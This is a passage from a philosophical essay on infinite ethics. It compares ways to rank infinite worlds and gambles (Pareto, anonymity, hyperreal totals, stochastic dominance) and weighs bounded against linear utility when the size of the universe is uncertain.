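| World C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | … |

A is better than B for the people at places 2, 6, 10 and so on, and worse for nobody. Under the Pareto principle for outcomes without risk, A is therefore the better world.

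But reassigning the lives in B turns it into A. The life at place 4 goes to the person at place 2, the life at place 8 to the person at place 4, the life at place 12 to the person at place 6, and so on, while the neutral lives go to the people at the odd-numbered places. Under anonymity, the principle that it makes no difference who has which life, A and B are therefore equally good. So the two principles contradict each other. This can't happen in a finite population, where reassigning lives never changes the number of happy people.

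Most people who want to rank infinite worlds keep Pareto and weaken anonymity. The obvious way is to require only finite anonymity, which says that relabelling finitely many people makes no difference. Swapping the lives at places 2 and 3 then makes no difference, but turning B into A might. Finite anonymity is consistent with Pareto, but Basu and Mitra (2003) proved in *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with InterGenerational Equity* that no function that assigns a real number to every infinite sequence of generations can satisfy both.

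The proof considers infinite streams of generations, each happy or neutral, and shows that numbers cannot represent the required ranking of these streams. The fractions between 0 and 1 can be put in a list, so we can assign the first fraction to the first generation, the second to the second, and so on. For any cutoff p between 0 and 1, stream p is the future in which a generation is happy if its fraction is below p and neutral otherwise. Making one of the neutral generations happy gives a new stream, p⁺, which is better than p by Pareto.

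For any cutoff q above p, stream q is better than p⁺. Infinitely many fractions lie between p and q, so q has infinitely many happy generations that p lacks. If the extra happy generation in p⁺ isn't one of them, finite anonymity lets us swap it with one that is. After the swap, every generation that is happy in p⁺ is also happy in q, and some others are happy only in q.

If each stream had a number for its value, the values of p and p⁺ would have a gap between them for every cutoff p, and no two gaps would overlap. Every gap would therefore contain a fraction of its own. But there are more cutoffs than fractions, because the cutoffs include all the irrational numbers, so the streams can't all be given such values.

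*On the impossibility of representing infinite utility streams* (Crespo, Nuñez and Rincón–Zapatero, 2009) reaches the same conclusion with a less demanding version of Pareto, which may ignore gains when only finitely many generations benefit.

She could rank outcomes without assigning them numbers. The economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that some complete rankings satisfy both Pareto and finite anonymity. Their existence depends on the axiom of choice, which guarantees that certain mathematical objects exist without giving any way to construct them. Later proofs showed that nobody can explicitly describe such a ranking, so it can't guide anyone's decisions.

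### Worlds that cannot be compared

Finite anonymity also misses part of what impartiality means. It allows a ranking to depend on the order of the places, although being third in the row is hardly morally important. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (Goodman and Lederman, 2024) instead uses permutation invariance, under which relabeling the people in two worlds in the same way doesn't change how the worlds compare. This condition permits A to be better than B, so it is compatible with Pareto.

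It is not compatible with a complete ranking, as worlds A and C show. Swapping places 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on turns A into C and C into A. If A were better than C, permutation invariance would make C better than A, which is a contradiction. The same contradiction arises if C is better than A.

A and C can't be equally good either. If they were, C would be better than B, because A is. But B's happy places (the multiples of four) and C's happy places (the odd numbers) don't overlap, so some relabelling swaps them and leaves everyone else unchanged. This relabelling turns B into C and C into B, so if C is better than B, B is also better than C, which is another contradiction. A and C are therefore incomparable, meaning that neither is at least as good as the other.

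Goodman and Lederman credit this result to Askell's *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics* (2018). Besides Pareto and transitivity, Askell assumes that any population can be relabelled and that the ranking depends only on the qualitative features of the two worlds, not on which people are in them. It follows that two worlds are typically incomparable when infinitely many people are better off in one and infinitely many are better off in the other. This holds whether the worlds contain the same people, different people or some of each.

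Adding judgments about particular cases cannot fill every gap in the ranking without giving up permutation invariance or Pareto. *Permutation-invariant social welfare orders are anonymous* (Goodman, 2025) shows that any complete ranking that satisfies permutation invariance also satisfies full anonymity, which conflicts with Pareto. *Infinite ethics and the limits of impartiality* reaches the related conclusion that a rational person who wants only what is best for each of infinitely many people has to care about some of them more than others.

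Incomparability matters less if someone's choice affects only finitely many people. That person can still say that preventing a famine is better, because doing so doesn't make infinitely many people worse off. But if the future is endless, even a small act may go on forever changing who meets whom and who is born. It may then benefit infinitely many people and harm infinitely many others.

### Adding up the differences

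The repair closest to a plain sum of welfare is to subtract each person's welfare in the second world from their welfare in the first, then add up the differences. If the sum is the same in any order, the first world is better when the sum is positive and worse when it is negative. If the sum depends on the order, this method doesn't rank the two worlds.

For A and B, the differences are 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 and so on, so A is better by an infinite amount. For A and C, they are −1, +1, −1, +1 and so on, and the total depends on the order in which they are added, so the rule doesn't rank them. It also doesn't rank a change that gives 1,000 units to everyone at an even-numbered place and takes 1 unit from everyone at an odd-numbered place, which most people would consider an easy case.

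Goodman and Lederman prove that if each world has only finitely many different welfare levels, summing differences makes every comparison that a ranking can make while satisfying Pareto, permutation invariance and an axiom they call quasi-independence. So someone who wants to rank the 1,000-for-1 change has to give up one of these conditions.

Quasi-independence is the axiom that if one world is at least as good as another, it remains so after we average each of them, person by person, with the same third world, whatever that third world is. This rules out the priority view. Suppose the value of each life is the square root of its welfare. Two people at levels 1 and 1 are then better than two at 0 and 2, with total scores of 2 and 1.41. If we average both options with the levels 2 and 0, the better option becomes 1.5 and 0.5, which scores 1.93, and the worse becomes 1 and 1, which scores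 2, so the ranking reverses. Someone who holds the priority view would reject the axiom and add up differences in the square roots instead.

Summing the differences between outcomes treats local choices linearly. Filling two more galaxies with good lives counts twice as much as filling one, however much good exists elsewhere.

She can't easily add diminishing returns over the whole universe to this. Since the total is infinite, she has to choose a reference universe that differs from each possible outcome by a finite amount of good, then apply her function to the difference. Changing the reference has the same effect as changing a known background. With x/(x+100), a different reference can switch her preference from 100 certain units to a 60% chance of 200, and nothing about the universe determines which reference is right.

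Only linear and exponential functions, which let her ignore a known background, avoid the problem. She could also use the universe in which she does nothing as her reference, but then she has a difference-making goal, with all its problems about baselines and dominance.

### Widening the region

Another approach uses the natural order of places and times. Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan proposed in 1997 that one world is better than another if every bounded region can be widened enough that the first world contains more good within it, however much further it is widened. Frank Arntzenius and Wilkinson have since defended other versions of this idea. For streams that start at some date, economists have a similar rule, the overtaking criterion, which compares running totals.

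Bostrom illustrates what this adds with an immortal person whose daily welfare could be 3, 2, 3, 2 and so on, or 4, 0, 4, 0 and so on. Summing the daily differences can't rank these lives, because the differences alternate between −1 and +2. But the running totals are 3, 5, 8, 10 for the first life and 4, 4, 8, 8 for the second, and the first stays ahead from the fourth day on. Even if the person has also existed forever in the past, every stretch of four or more days contains more good in the first life.

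For a finite gain, comparing outcomes over wider and wider regions ranks them the same way as summing their differences. Once the region contains the whole gain, widening it further doesn't change the difference between the outcomes' totals.

The drawback of this rule is that moving people around can make the world better or worse, even if nobody's life changes. It can even make the world worse when everyone gains. Suppose everyone in world A gains 0.1 units and then moves, so that the happy people live at every fourth place instead of every second. The first 100 places used to contain 50 units of good and now contain 35, with 25 from happy lives and 10 from the gains, so the rule ranks the new world lower. Askell takes cases like this as a reason to prefer Pareto for people over any rule that relies on regions.

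Pareto for people can also conflict with Pareto for times. This happens in a world of infinitely many immortal people where person 1 suffers on day 1, person 2 suffers on days 1 and 2, and so on, and each person is happy for ever afterwards. The world is wonderful if we consider one person at a time, because everyone has a finite amount of misery followed by endless happiness. But it is dreadful if we consider one day at a time, because on any given day only finitely many people have finished suffering and infinitely many have not.

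*Infinite utility* (2021) traces this conflict to the philosopher James Cain and, like many philosophers, considers it decisive against treating times as the basic units. But treating people as the basic units has a drawback too. Different people will be born in later centuries depending on whether a society conserves a resource or uses it up. The person-centred principles in the literature then can't compare the two futures, even if later generations would live much worse lives after the resource ran out.

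### Averages

She could also rank worlds by average welfare per place, or by the density of good in space and time. World A has an average of ½ and world B has ¼. Averages are ordinary numbers, so she can use them with probabilities to calculate expected values.

But a finite gain, such as preventing a famine, doesn't change an average over infinitely many places, so this repair doesn't help with the choice that caused the paralysis. Some infinite gains don't change the average either. Suppose she could create a happy life at every place whose number is a perfect square (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on). She would create infinitely many happy lives, but they become so sparse that the average stays the same.

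Tarsney and Thomas suggest that average utilitarians can avoid this if they can affect only a finite part of an infinite world. They should then use the critical-level view that average utilitarianism approaches as the background population grows, with the background's average welfare as the critical level, which makes the value of local changes linear again.

Both versions need a well-defined average, and in an infinite world the average depends on how the lives are arranged. A and B contain the same lives in a different order, yet the average in one is double the average in the other. An average also doesn't measure size. Bostrom points out that anyone who thinks more good is better has to rank every infinite world with a positive density above every finite one, which leads back to fanaticism.

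### Weights that shrink

Giving distant places less weight can make the total finite. For example, if place 1 has a weight of 1/2, place 2 has 1/4, place 3 has 1/8 and so on, then World A is worth 1/3, B is worth 1/15 and C is worth 2/3.

Weights give her a complete ranking that uses ordinary numbers and satisfies Pareto. The ranking violates finite anonymity, as it must by Basu and Mitra's theorem. C is worth twice as much as A, although they differ only in that neighbours have traded lives. One gain at place 1 is worth about a million gains of the same size at place 21.

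Slower rates of decline only postpone this. If the weights have a finite sum, some finite group of places must have 99% of all the weight, and the infinitely many other places share the remaining 1%. Her goal is therefore nearly local, though it nominally covers the whole universe. Bostrom quotes Derek Parfit's remark that nobody thinks we may care less about the effects of our acts at some rate per yard. Bostrom also notes that weights fail to give a finite total if the good at each place grows faster than the weights shrink, as when the weights halve and the amounts triple. That objection doesn't apply if there is a limit to how much good one place can hold.

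Some people would instead weight each place by the length of the shortest description that picks it out, giving more weight to places with shorter descriptions. If each extra binary digit halves the weight, a place that needs 20 more digits than another gets about a millionth of the weight. This favours places near conspicuous landmarks, rather than the agent's own surroundings as such. The lengths also depend on the language of the descriptions, and it is hard to see why a life should matter less because its location takes more digits to describe.

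An advantage of weights is that the total is finite, so she can shape her goal by applying a function such as x/(x+100) to it, and the result will depend on her actions.

### Infinite numbers

In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) gives every place full weight and measures total welfare in hyperreal numbers, which can be infinite. An endless sequence of ordinary numbers defines a hyperreal number, so the running totals of a stream of welfare define its value. A stream of 1s has the running totals 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, and Ord calls its value ω. A stream of 2s is worth 2ω, and changing a single 1 to an 8 in the stream of 1s gives ω + 7. Happy lives at the square-numbered places do not change the average, but they are worth about √ω.

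The table starts from a world with 1 unit at every place and compares how much two changes are worth under each rule.

| Rule | 1 more unit at place n only | 1 more unit at every place |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | No difference | No difference |
| Summing differences | 1 | Infinitely better |
| Average | 0 | 1 |
| Weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | 1/2ⁿ | 1 |
| Hyperreal total | 1 | ω |

Only the hyperreal total measures both changes and values a finite gain the same wherever it occurs. Ord compares the plain sum to an overexposed photo that has turned pure white, and the average to a dark filter that restores the bright areas but loses detail in the shadows.

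Hyperreal numbers also let her use a bounded function in an infinite universe. If her utility is x/(x+100) and the total is ω, her utility is infinitely close to 1 without reaching it. Adding a finite gain g raises it by about 100g/ω², an infinitely small but positive amount. A gain of 200 raises it almost exactly twice as much as a gain of 100, so she values finite changes almost linearly, as she would with a vast finite background. The exponential function is again an exception, because with it she is just as cautious as she would be in an empty universe.

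However, the method sometimes requires an arbitrary choice. The running totals of C are 1, 1, 2, 2, ... and those of A are 0, 1, 1, 2, ..., so C is ahead at every odd position and level at every even one. Deciding whether C is worth more with hyperreals requires a rule, called an ultrafilter, that selects which of these two sets of positions counts. There are many ultrafilters, and none is more natural than the others. Ord prefers to accept only the comparisons that come out the same under every ultrafilter. But then he ranks streams exactly as the overtaking criterion does, and the hyperreals add only a measure of how much better one stream is than another.

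The value also depends on where the adding starts. Inserting a neutral period before the stream 1, 2, 3, 4, … produces 0, 1, 2, 3, … and lowers the value by ω, though it seems only to delay everything by one step. Ord replies that anyone who accepts Pareto has to agree that the value falls, because taking 1 unit from every period of the original stream gives the same stream. This is a fair reply for time, which may have a beginning. In space, however, he would add up the good inside a sphere or cube that grows from a central point, and he admits that our universe doesn't seem to have a centre.

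Ord hopes these numbers will weaken a common argument for bounded utility, that only a bound avoids infinite values. They do weaken it for infinite outcomes. But the contradictions from infinite gambles don't depend on the number system, so they still support a bound.

### Gambles between infinite worlds

Someone who doesn't know what her acts will lead to needs more than a ranking of worlds. In one of Bostrom's examples, every place starts with 1 unit. One act adds 2 units at a single place for certain. Another adds 3 units with probability 1 − p and nothing with probability p. Knowing only that 3 extra units are better than 2, and 2 better than none, doesn't settle which act is better. With hyperreal totals, the expected totals are ω + 2 and ω + 3(1 − p), so the risky act is better if p is below 1/3. Summing differences gives the same answer without infinite numbers.

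Arntzenius, Bostrom and others have suggested comparing gambles that affect infinitely many places by calculating the expected good at each place and then treating those expectations as if they were certain. Wilkinson objects that this violates basic principles of decision theory.

A coin-toss example shows how ranking outcomes can go wrong. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that takes n tosses, option A adds 2ⁿ units at place n, and option B adds 2ⁿ + ½ units at place n + 1. B adds half a unit more than A however many tosses it takes.

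| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gain with A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |
| Expected gain with B | 0 | 1.25 | 1.125 | 1.0625 | … |

Compared with A place by place, B loses 1 at the first place and gains a total of ¼ + ⅛ + … = ½ across the others. So the method ranks A above B by half a unit, although B is certain to do more good. The case relies on an infinite gamble with unlimited gains, and such gambles cause trouble for linear utility in any universe. Wilkinson proposes comparing whole worlds first and bringing in the probabilities afterwards, which works with almost any way of ranking the worlds.

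Stochastic dominance can rank some options that have no expected value. Suppose that, whatever an agent does, there is a 50% chance that the world contains infinite net good and a 49% chance that it contains infinite net bad. In the remaining 1% of cases the world is finite, and she can make it worth either 10 units or 5. Neither option has an expected value, because each combines positive and negative infinity. But the first option has at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching 10. *Exceeding Expectations (2018)*, which defends stochastic dominance as a general theory of choice, argues that it handles infinite worlds better than expected value does. In this example, however, the ranking depends only on the cases in which the world is finite, as it does with the bounded function.

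### What cosmology says

In standard cosmology, space is infinite if its curvature is zero or negative, unless it loops back on itself as the surface of a doughnut does. Askell cites data from the WMAP and Planck satellites as strong evidence that the curvature of the observable universe is zero. But no measurement can show that the curvature is exactly zero, and even a slight positive curvature would make the universe finite, though enormous.

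Askell finds better evidence in the theory of inflation, according to which the universe expanded extremely fast just after the Big Bang. Physicists introduced it partly to explain why the background radiation looks almost the same in opposite directions, even though light has not had time to travel between those regions. In many versions of the theory, inflation always continues somewhere but ends in infinitely many separate pockets, each of which may be infinite. If every large enough region has some fixed chance of producing life, an infinite universe almost certainly contains infinitely many living beings.

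None of this is settled, but a person with a universe-wide goal can't reasonably assign zero probability to an infinite universe, and any higher probability causes paralysis if they rank outcomes by the plain sum.

### How much anyone can reach

Even if the universe is infinite, we may be able to affect only a finite part of it. In *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, Sandberg and Manheim (2021) argue that under known physics, our decisions can create only a finite amount of value. Nothing travels faster than light, so the resources a civilization can reach grow at most with the cube of time, and the expansion of the universe limits their total even in the very long run.

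The argument begins with economic growth. At 2% a year, the world economy would be 10⁸⁶⁰ times its present size in 100,000 years. In that time humanity could reach no further than our own galaxy, which would hold about 4 × 10⁴⁰ people if all of its mass were turned into human bodies. Even if each of them produced as much every year as the whole world does now, growth over the period would average only about 0.1% a year.

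They then extend the argument to value of any kind. A region of space can store only a limited amount of information, which they put at 10¹³⁴ bits for our galaxy. If value depends on how matter is arranged, only finitely many arrangements are possible. If it depends on what someone cares about, a physical brain has to represent it, and a brain of finite size can distinguish only finitely many levels of value.

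If every difference an agent can make is finite, she can compare all her options by summing differences, and she will do so linearly. This doesn't help someone who applies a bounded function to the plain total, because the total may be infinite even if her own contribution is finite. It also doesn't fully help someone who counts correlated choices, since infinitely many distant agents who decide as she does could together make an infinite difference.

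Bostrom had already considered limiting ethics to what our acts can cause, but saw that this might not rule out infinite effects. Physics may be wrong about the speed of light, or the universe may go through endless cycles that our acts can influence. If an agent gives any positive probability to such a possibility, the expected difference she makes may be infinite or undefined. Sandberg and Manheim concede that they can't justify giving infinite value a probability of zero, but they consider their assumptions likely enough for practical purposes.

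For a linear agent who uses hyperreal values, a one-in-a-billion chance of ω units, an infinite amount, is worth more than any finite amount of good. So she should let a famine happen if that raises the chance of an infinite gain by one in a billion, unless preventing it would raise that chance by at least as much. An agent whose utility is a bounded function of the difference she makes would value the same chance at no more than a billionth of the distance to her bound, and she would prevent the famine.

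## Choosing when the right function or the size of the universe is unknown

The choice between preventing the famine and chasing the infinite gain depended on whether her function was linear or bounded, and she may not know which it should be. She probably doesn't know how much good exists elsewhere either. Both kinds of uncertainty can change what she should do.

### When the background might be small

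Suppose an agent's utility is u = x/(x + 10⁶), where x is the total number of units of good, and the background B is equally likely to be 10³ or 10⁹ units. One more unit adds about 10⁶/(B + 10⁶)² utility. That is about 10⁻⁶ in the small universe and 10⁻¹² in the large one, so a unit of good counts a million times as much in the small universe.

If one project would add 1 unit in the small universe and nothing in the large one, and another would add 100,000 units in the large universe and nothing in the small one, she should choose the first project. Its expected utility is about ten times as high. She acts mainly as though the universe were small, even if she thinks it probably isn't.

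This weakens the earlier result that a large background makes her nearly linear about local choices. Suppose she can choose between a million units for certain and a 60% chance of two million. She should gamble if the background is 10⁹ and take the sure million if it is 10³. But the difference in expected utility between the two options is about 500,000 times as large with the smaller background. She should therefore take the sure million unless her probability for the smaller background is below about one in 500,000. She has to be almost certain that a great deal of good exists elsewhere before she can treat value as linear in local choices.

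The logarithm gives nearly the same ratio of a million to one. With 1−exp(−x/10⁶), the ratio is about 10⁴³⁴. With the exponential, she can ignore a background that is independent of what her options yield, but here the yield depends on which universe she is in. Only a linear function gives a unit of good the same weight in both universes.

Correlated decisions push the other way. If the larger universe contains a million times as many agents who decide as she does, and she counts what they all do together, then one unit each adds up to a million times as many units there, and the two universes count equally. But this doesn't always restore the balance. With backgrounds of 10⁹ and 10¹⁵, a unit in the smaller universe counts about 10¹² times as much, so even with a million times as many agents in the larger universe, the smaller one would still count about a million times as much.

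### The smallest universe of all

The smallest universe an agent could consider contains only herself. In *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism*, Tarsney shows how this possibility affects someone who maximizes average welfare. In his example, Ava assigns a one-in-a-billion chance to solipsism, the hypothesis that nobody else exists. If solipsism is false, she thinks there are 10¹⁸ beings with welfare, including past animals. She can take one unit of welfare for herself or give a thousand units each to a thousand others.

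If the others are real, Ava's generosity raises the average by 10⁻¹², a million times as much as her selfishness would. But if she is alone, taking the unit for herself raises the average by a whole unit. The probability that she is alone is one in a billion, so this possibility gives the selfish act an expected value of 10⁻⁹. That is a thousand times the expected value of the generous act, so she should be selfish.

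She could avoid this by giving solipsism a low enough probability, but Tarsney thinks one in a billion is already low. He puts at most 90% on our ordinary picture of the world being basically right, and at most 90% of the remainder on possibilities nobody has thought of. That leaves at least 1% for the known alternatives, and he sees no reason to think solipsism is millions of times less likely than the rest. In his informal social media poll, the median answer among those who gave a single figure was also 1%.

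Variable-value views have a milder version of the problem. Tarsney's example multiplies the average welfare of a population of n by n/(n+10⁹), which has the same form as x/(x+k). If the real world contains 10²² beings and the chance of solipsism is again one in a billion, an agent should value one unit of welfare for herself as much as 10,000 units or more for strangers.

A bounded function of total welfare can have the same result. If her utility is x/(x+k), where x is total welfare and k is far more than the good in one life, a unit of good adds about 1/k if she is alone and k/(B+k)² if B units exist elsewhere. At a one-in-a-billion chance of solipsism, she should count her own interests twice as much as a stranger's once B reaches about 31,600 times k, and a thousand times as much at a million times k. This is awkward because she also needs B to be much larger than k for her utility to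 be nearly linear.

Ignoring very small probabilities would deal with solipsism but not with small universes in general. In Tarsney's example, an average utilitarian gives a 1% chance, which is too high to ignore, to a universe that will only ever contain 10²⁰ beings with welfare, and a 99% chance to one with 10⁵⁰. The same gain in welfare changes the average 10³⁰ times as much in the smaller universe, so it counts about 10²⁸ times as much in expectation.

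She could change how she handles risk instead. Teruji Thomas has suggested ranking prospects by expected total welfare divided by expected population, which stops small populations from dominating. Tarsney objects that this can recommend an option that is worse whatever happens. In his example, a coin decides between two states:

| | Heads | Tails | Expected total ÷ expected population |
|---|---|---|---|
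| Option 1 | 1 person at 10 | 9 people at 20 | 190 ÷ 10 = 19 |
| Option 2 | 9 people at 11 | 1 person at 21 | 120 ÷ 10 = 12 |

Option 2 has the higher average on heads and on tails, yet option 1 gets the higher score.

*Saving Average Utilitarianism from Tarsney* appeals to the self-indication assumption, which makes a hypothesis more probable in proportion to the number of observers it implies. If Ava's 10¹⁸ beings all count as observers, the assumption multiplies the odds of the populated world by 10¹⁸, which exactly cancels the extra weight her average gave to solipsism. For x/(x+k) with a large background, it cancels only part of the extra weight, because the value of a unit falls with the square of the background. Another drawback is that the assumption makes her nearly certain that she lives in the largest universe she can imagine, whatever astronomers find.

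### How a wide spread of backgrounds can settle the choice

All of these cases spread the probability over only a few sizes. Real uncertainty about the total amount of good is more likely to cover an enormous range, and Tarsney argues in *Exceeding Expectations* that this changes the problem. He proposes a theory that needs no utility function, in which an option is permissible if and only if no alternative stochastically dominates it.

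On its own, this theory permits almost anything. For example, a gamble might have a 50% chance of saving two lives and a 50% chance of causing one death. It is more likely than doing nothing to save two lives, but also more likely to cause a death. Neither option dominates the other, so the theory permits both.

With an uncertain background, measured in lives, the gamble can change whether the total reaches any given level L. It helps if she wins and the background is up to two lives below L, because the total then reaches L when it otherwise would not. It hurts if she loses and the background is less than one life above L. Winning and losing are equally likely, but the range of backgrounds where the gamble can help is twice as wide. So if the background's probability density never changes by more than a factor of two across any three-life range, the gamble gives a higher chance of reaching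 every level. It then dominates doing nothing, so she must take it.

Tarsney tries this with modest uncertainty, where the agent is 95% sure that the background lies within 500 lives of zero. The gamble still has a 50% chance of causing one death, but the size and probability of the gain vary.

| Lives saved if the gamble succeeds | Chance of success that makes the expected gain positive | Chance of success that makes the gamble dominant |
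|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 25.2% |
| 2,000 | 0.025% | 0.30% |

Dominance is almost as demanding as maximizing expected lives saved when the prize is small, but with the large prize she may refuse until the chance of success is twelve times what expected value requires. Raising the prize further would not lower the 0.30% threshold, because a gain of 2,000 already lifts nearly every low background past the level in question, and a larger gain would lift almost no others.

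The lowest chance at which a long shot can dominate saving one life for certain falls as the uncertainty widens. It is roughly one divided by the width of the range that holds the middle half of the probability. Tarsney thinks that width should be at least a billion lives for the universe as a whole. Taking a chance well above one in a billion of creating 10⁵² future lives would then be compulsory, but taking a 10⁻³⁰ chance would be optional, even though it yields 10²² lives in expectation.

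Stochastic dominance helps someone who does not know her own utility function. Every increasing function of the total respects it, whether the function is x, log(1+x) or x/(x+k), so when one option dominates, she can choose it without deciding which function is hers. If the background is uncertain enough, one option dominates in most ordinary choices.

### What the argument assumes

Tarsney requires that the value of an agent's choice adds to the background value, and that the background value is independent of what she chooses and of how her gamble turns out. This independence fails when her decisions are correlated with those of similar agents and larger universes contain more of them.

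He also requires that the probabilities not fall off too fast, meaning that there is some limit on how much more likely any one-unit interval is than the next. He finds it hard to see how anyone could violate this at totals very far from zero. Such a person would have to think, for example, that the total is far more likely to lie in one one-unit interval near minus 19 trillion than in the interval next to it, with no evidence bearing on the difference. They would have to be even more confident about totals further from zero. And if they give even a small probability to a theory on which the probabilities fall slowly, that theory determines the far ends of their distribution.

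For the size of a finite universe, he uses a prior that Vardanyan and colleagues proposed in 2009. On this prior, a universe at least a thousand times as large is only a hundred times less probable. The probability falls so slowly with size that a linear agent has no finite expected utility, but stochastic dominance can still rank her options.

The argument is weaker if some of the probability is concentrated at a single value. Suppose the background is spread over a billion units, so that each one-unit interval has a chance of about one in a billion, and add a one-in-a-million chance that the total elsewhere is exactly zero. The gamble between saving two lives and causing one death now lowers her chance of a total of at least zero, so it no longer dominates. For small choices, she can reply that the probability isn't concentrated this way, because even if Earth has the only life in the universe,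 nobody knows the total welfare of its past animals to within a billion units. But that uncertainty is tiny compared with the stakes of a choice about billions of galaxies. At that scale, the chance that nothing else of value exists is in effect concentrated around a single value, so her choice depends on her function.

Tarsney's distribution also has to extend indefinitely below zero. If her goal counts good lives and ignores bad ones, the background has a minimum, and one unit for certain guarantees a total at least one unit above that minimum. A gamble that might yield nothing can't guarantee this, so it can't dominate the certain unit.

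*Infinite Ethics 101* (2022) accepts dominance as a backup for cases where expected values fail, but calls it absurd to give no ranking whenever neither option dominates. For example, neither a 51% chance of saving ten lives nor a 50% chance of saving a thousand dominates the other if the background is known precisely, so Tarsney's theory lets someone choose the first. Tarsney grants this and relies on the background being uncertain. It is strange, though, that the worse-looking choice would become permissible if an astronomer measured the total exactly.

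Others may worry that the theory demands too much. If an agent's uncertainty spans 10³⁰ lives instead of a billion, the cutoff drops to around 10⁻³⁰, and she must accept most of the long shots that the theory was meant to make optional. Tarsney answers that the case for dominance is much stronger than our intuitions about such gambles, so we should count this requirement as a discovery. That is reasonable if the spread of her probabilities reflects evidence, but at the largest scales the spread mostly reflects a choice of prior.

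He has little to say about infinite universes, where the result depends on how one compares infinite totals.

### Averaging linear and bounded views

When no option dominates, she must decide how much weight to give each function. The natural method is to average them, weighting each by her credence in it, as she would with any other uncertainty. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the difficulty with this method by supposing she finds three utilitarian views equally plausible.

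| | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The average value of the utopia is about 0.53, so she should give up a guaranteed utopia for a gamble between the best future and extinction only if the gamble has at least a 53% chance of producing the best future.

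But each column has its own arbitrary unit. Setting the best future to 1 on every view assumes that the step from extinction to the best future is equally important on all three, and nothing in the views requires that. Someone could equally well match them at other points. The table below shows how much this choice matters by applying four methods to the same figures. The variance method needs a prior over outcomes, which for illustration is 1% each for the best and worst futures and 49% each for the utopia and extinction.

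| What is equal across the views | Chance of the best future needed to risk the utopia |
|---|---|
| The step from extinction to the best future | 53% |
| The step from the worst future to the best | 40% |
| The standard deviation of value | 20% |
| Whatever each pair of views seems to share | 0.03% |

The last method compares the views two at a time. The unbounded view and the one that is bounded only above both treat bads linearly, so Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that the worst future has the same disvalue on both. This multiplies every value in the unbounded column by 10,000. The two bounded views seem to differ only about bads, so the difference in value between extinction and the best future stays the same on both. The best future is then worth 10,000 on the unbounded view and 1 on the others, so the unbounded view determines nearly everything.

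Moorhouse and MacAskill also compare a safe plan with an ambitious one. The safe plan has a 90% chance of the utopia, with the rest split evenly between a near-best future and extinction. The ambitious plan has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. If we use the best and worst futures from the table and match the step from extinction to the best future, the safe plan scores 0.53 and the ambitious plan scores −333. With pairwise matching, the safe plan scores 167 and the ambitious plan scores 1,667. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that matching by variance makes the two plans nearly equal.

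They reject scaling by the best or worst reachable future because that scale depends on how much of the universe humanity can reach. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the affectable universe is more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Before that discovery, someone might have been split evenly between a linear and a bounded view. Suppose that on the linear view, project A is better than project B by one utopia, or 0.0001 of the value of the best future, while on the bounded view, B is better by 0.00005. The average of the two views then favours A.

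After the discovery, the best future is a billion times better on the linear view, so A's advantage shrinks to 10⁻¹³ of that future's value. The best future on the bounded view was already close to the limit, so B's advantage hardly changes. The average now favours B, even though both projects do the same things as before. It seems absurd that a linear view should lose its influence over ordinary projects because more turns out to be at stake.

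Scaling by variance avoids this only if she fixes the prior in advance. If she updates it, a larger universe means a wider spread of value on the linear view, and dividing by that spread shrinks the view's weight in the same way. With the slowly falling prior that Tarsney uses for the size of the universe, the spread could be infinite, in which case the linear view would get no weight.

Pairwise matching isn't sensitive to astronomy in this way, but it makes a bound nearly useless for avoiding long shots to anyone who has doubts about the bound. If she is 99% sure of the view that is bounded above and below and has 1% credence in the unbounded view, she should still risk the utopia for a 0.8% chance of the best future. If the best future were worth a billion utopias instead of 10,000, a chance of about one in ten million would be enough. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*,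 argues that averaging across moral views inherits fanaticism from expected value theory.

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude only that, on the more plausible methods, the step from extinction to the best future should count for more on the unbounded view than on the bounded ones. Their case depends on the judgment that the views share a scale for bads. Someone who thinks a bounded view measures something different altogether has no reason to accept that shared scale.

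### A deal between small and large universes

Bargaining avoids the need for a common scale. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a "moral parliament", in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to its credence and the delegates negotiate. In *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?* (2014), Wei Dai considered what happens if the delegates can trade votes between possible universes of different sizes.

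Such trades can benefit both sides because delegates differ in where they have most to gain. For example, one delegate may want as many people as possible to keep moral rules, while another may care only about the total effect of what people do. If influence is spread very unequally, the least influential 75% of people might have about 38% of the total impact. If the delegates share control over everyone equally, each gets half of what she wants. If the first delegate instead takes the least influential 75% and the second takes the most influential 25%, the first gets 75% of what she wants and the second gets about 62%.

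The same reasoning applies when the size of the universe is unknown. Suppose the reachable resources are equally likely to be 1 unit or a million, and two delegates bargain before they know which. One has a linear utility function, and the other has the bounded function x/(x+0.1), where x is the amount she controls.

| | Equal shares | After a trade |
|---|---|---|
| Linear delegate controls (small, large) | 0.5, 500,000 | 0, 999,990 |
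| Bounded delegate controls (small, large) | 0.5, 500,000 | 1, 10 |
| Expected amount for the linear delegate | 250,000 | 499,995 |
| Expected utility for the bounded delegate | 0.917 | 0.950 |

Both delegates gain when the linear one gives up the small universe entirely and takes almost all of the large one. If we find that our universe is small compared with what might have existed, the bounded view should therefore guide what we do here. Scaling by the best future has the opposite effect, giving the linear view less weight when the universe proves larger.

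One objection is that nobody made this deal. You don't owe a stranger money for a bet he never offered, even if you would have accepted it and lost. A linear agent in a small universe also has nothing to gain there by handing over control. In the 2018 post *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai restates the idea as a reason to act as if the deal had been made, but concedes that a total utilitarian may not accept it.

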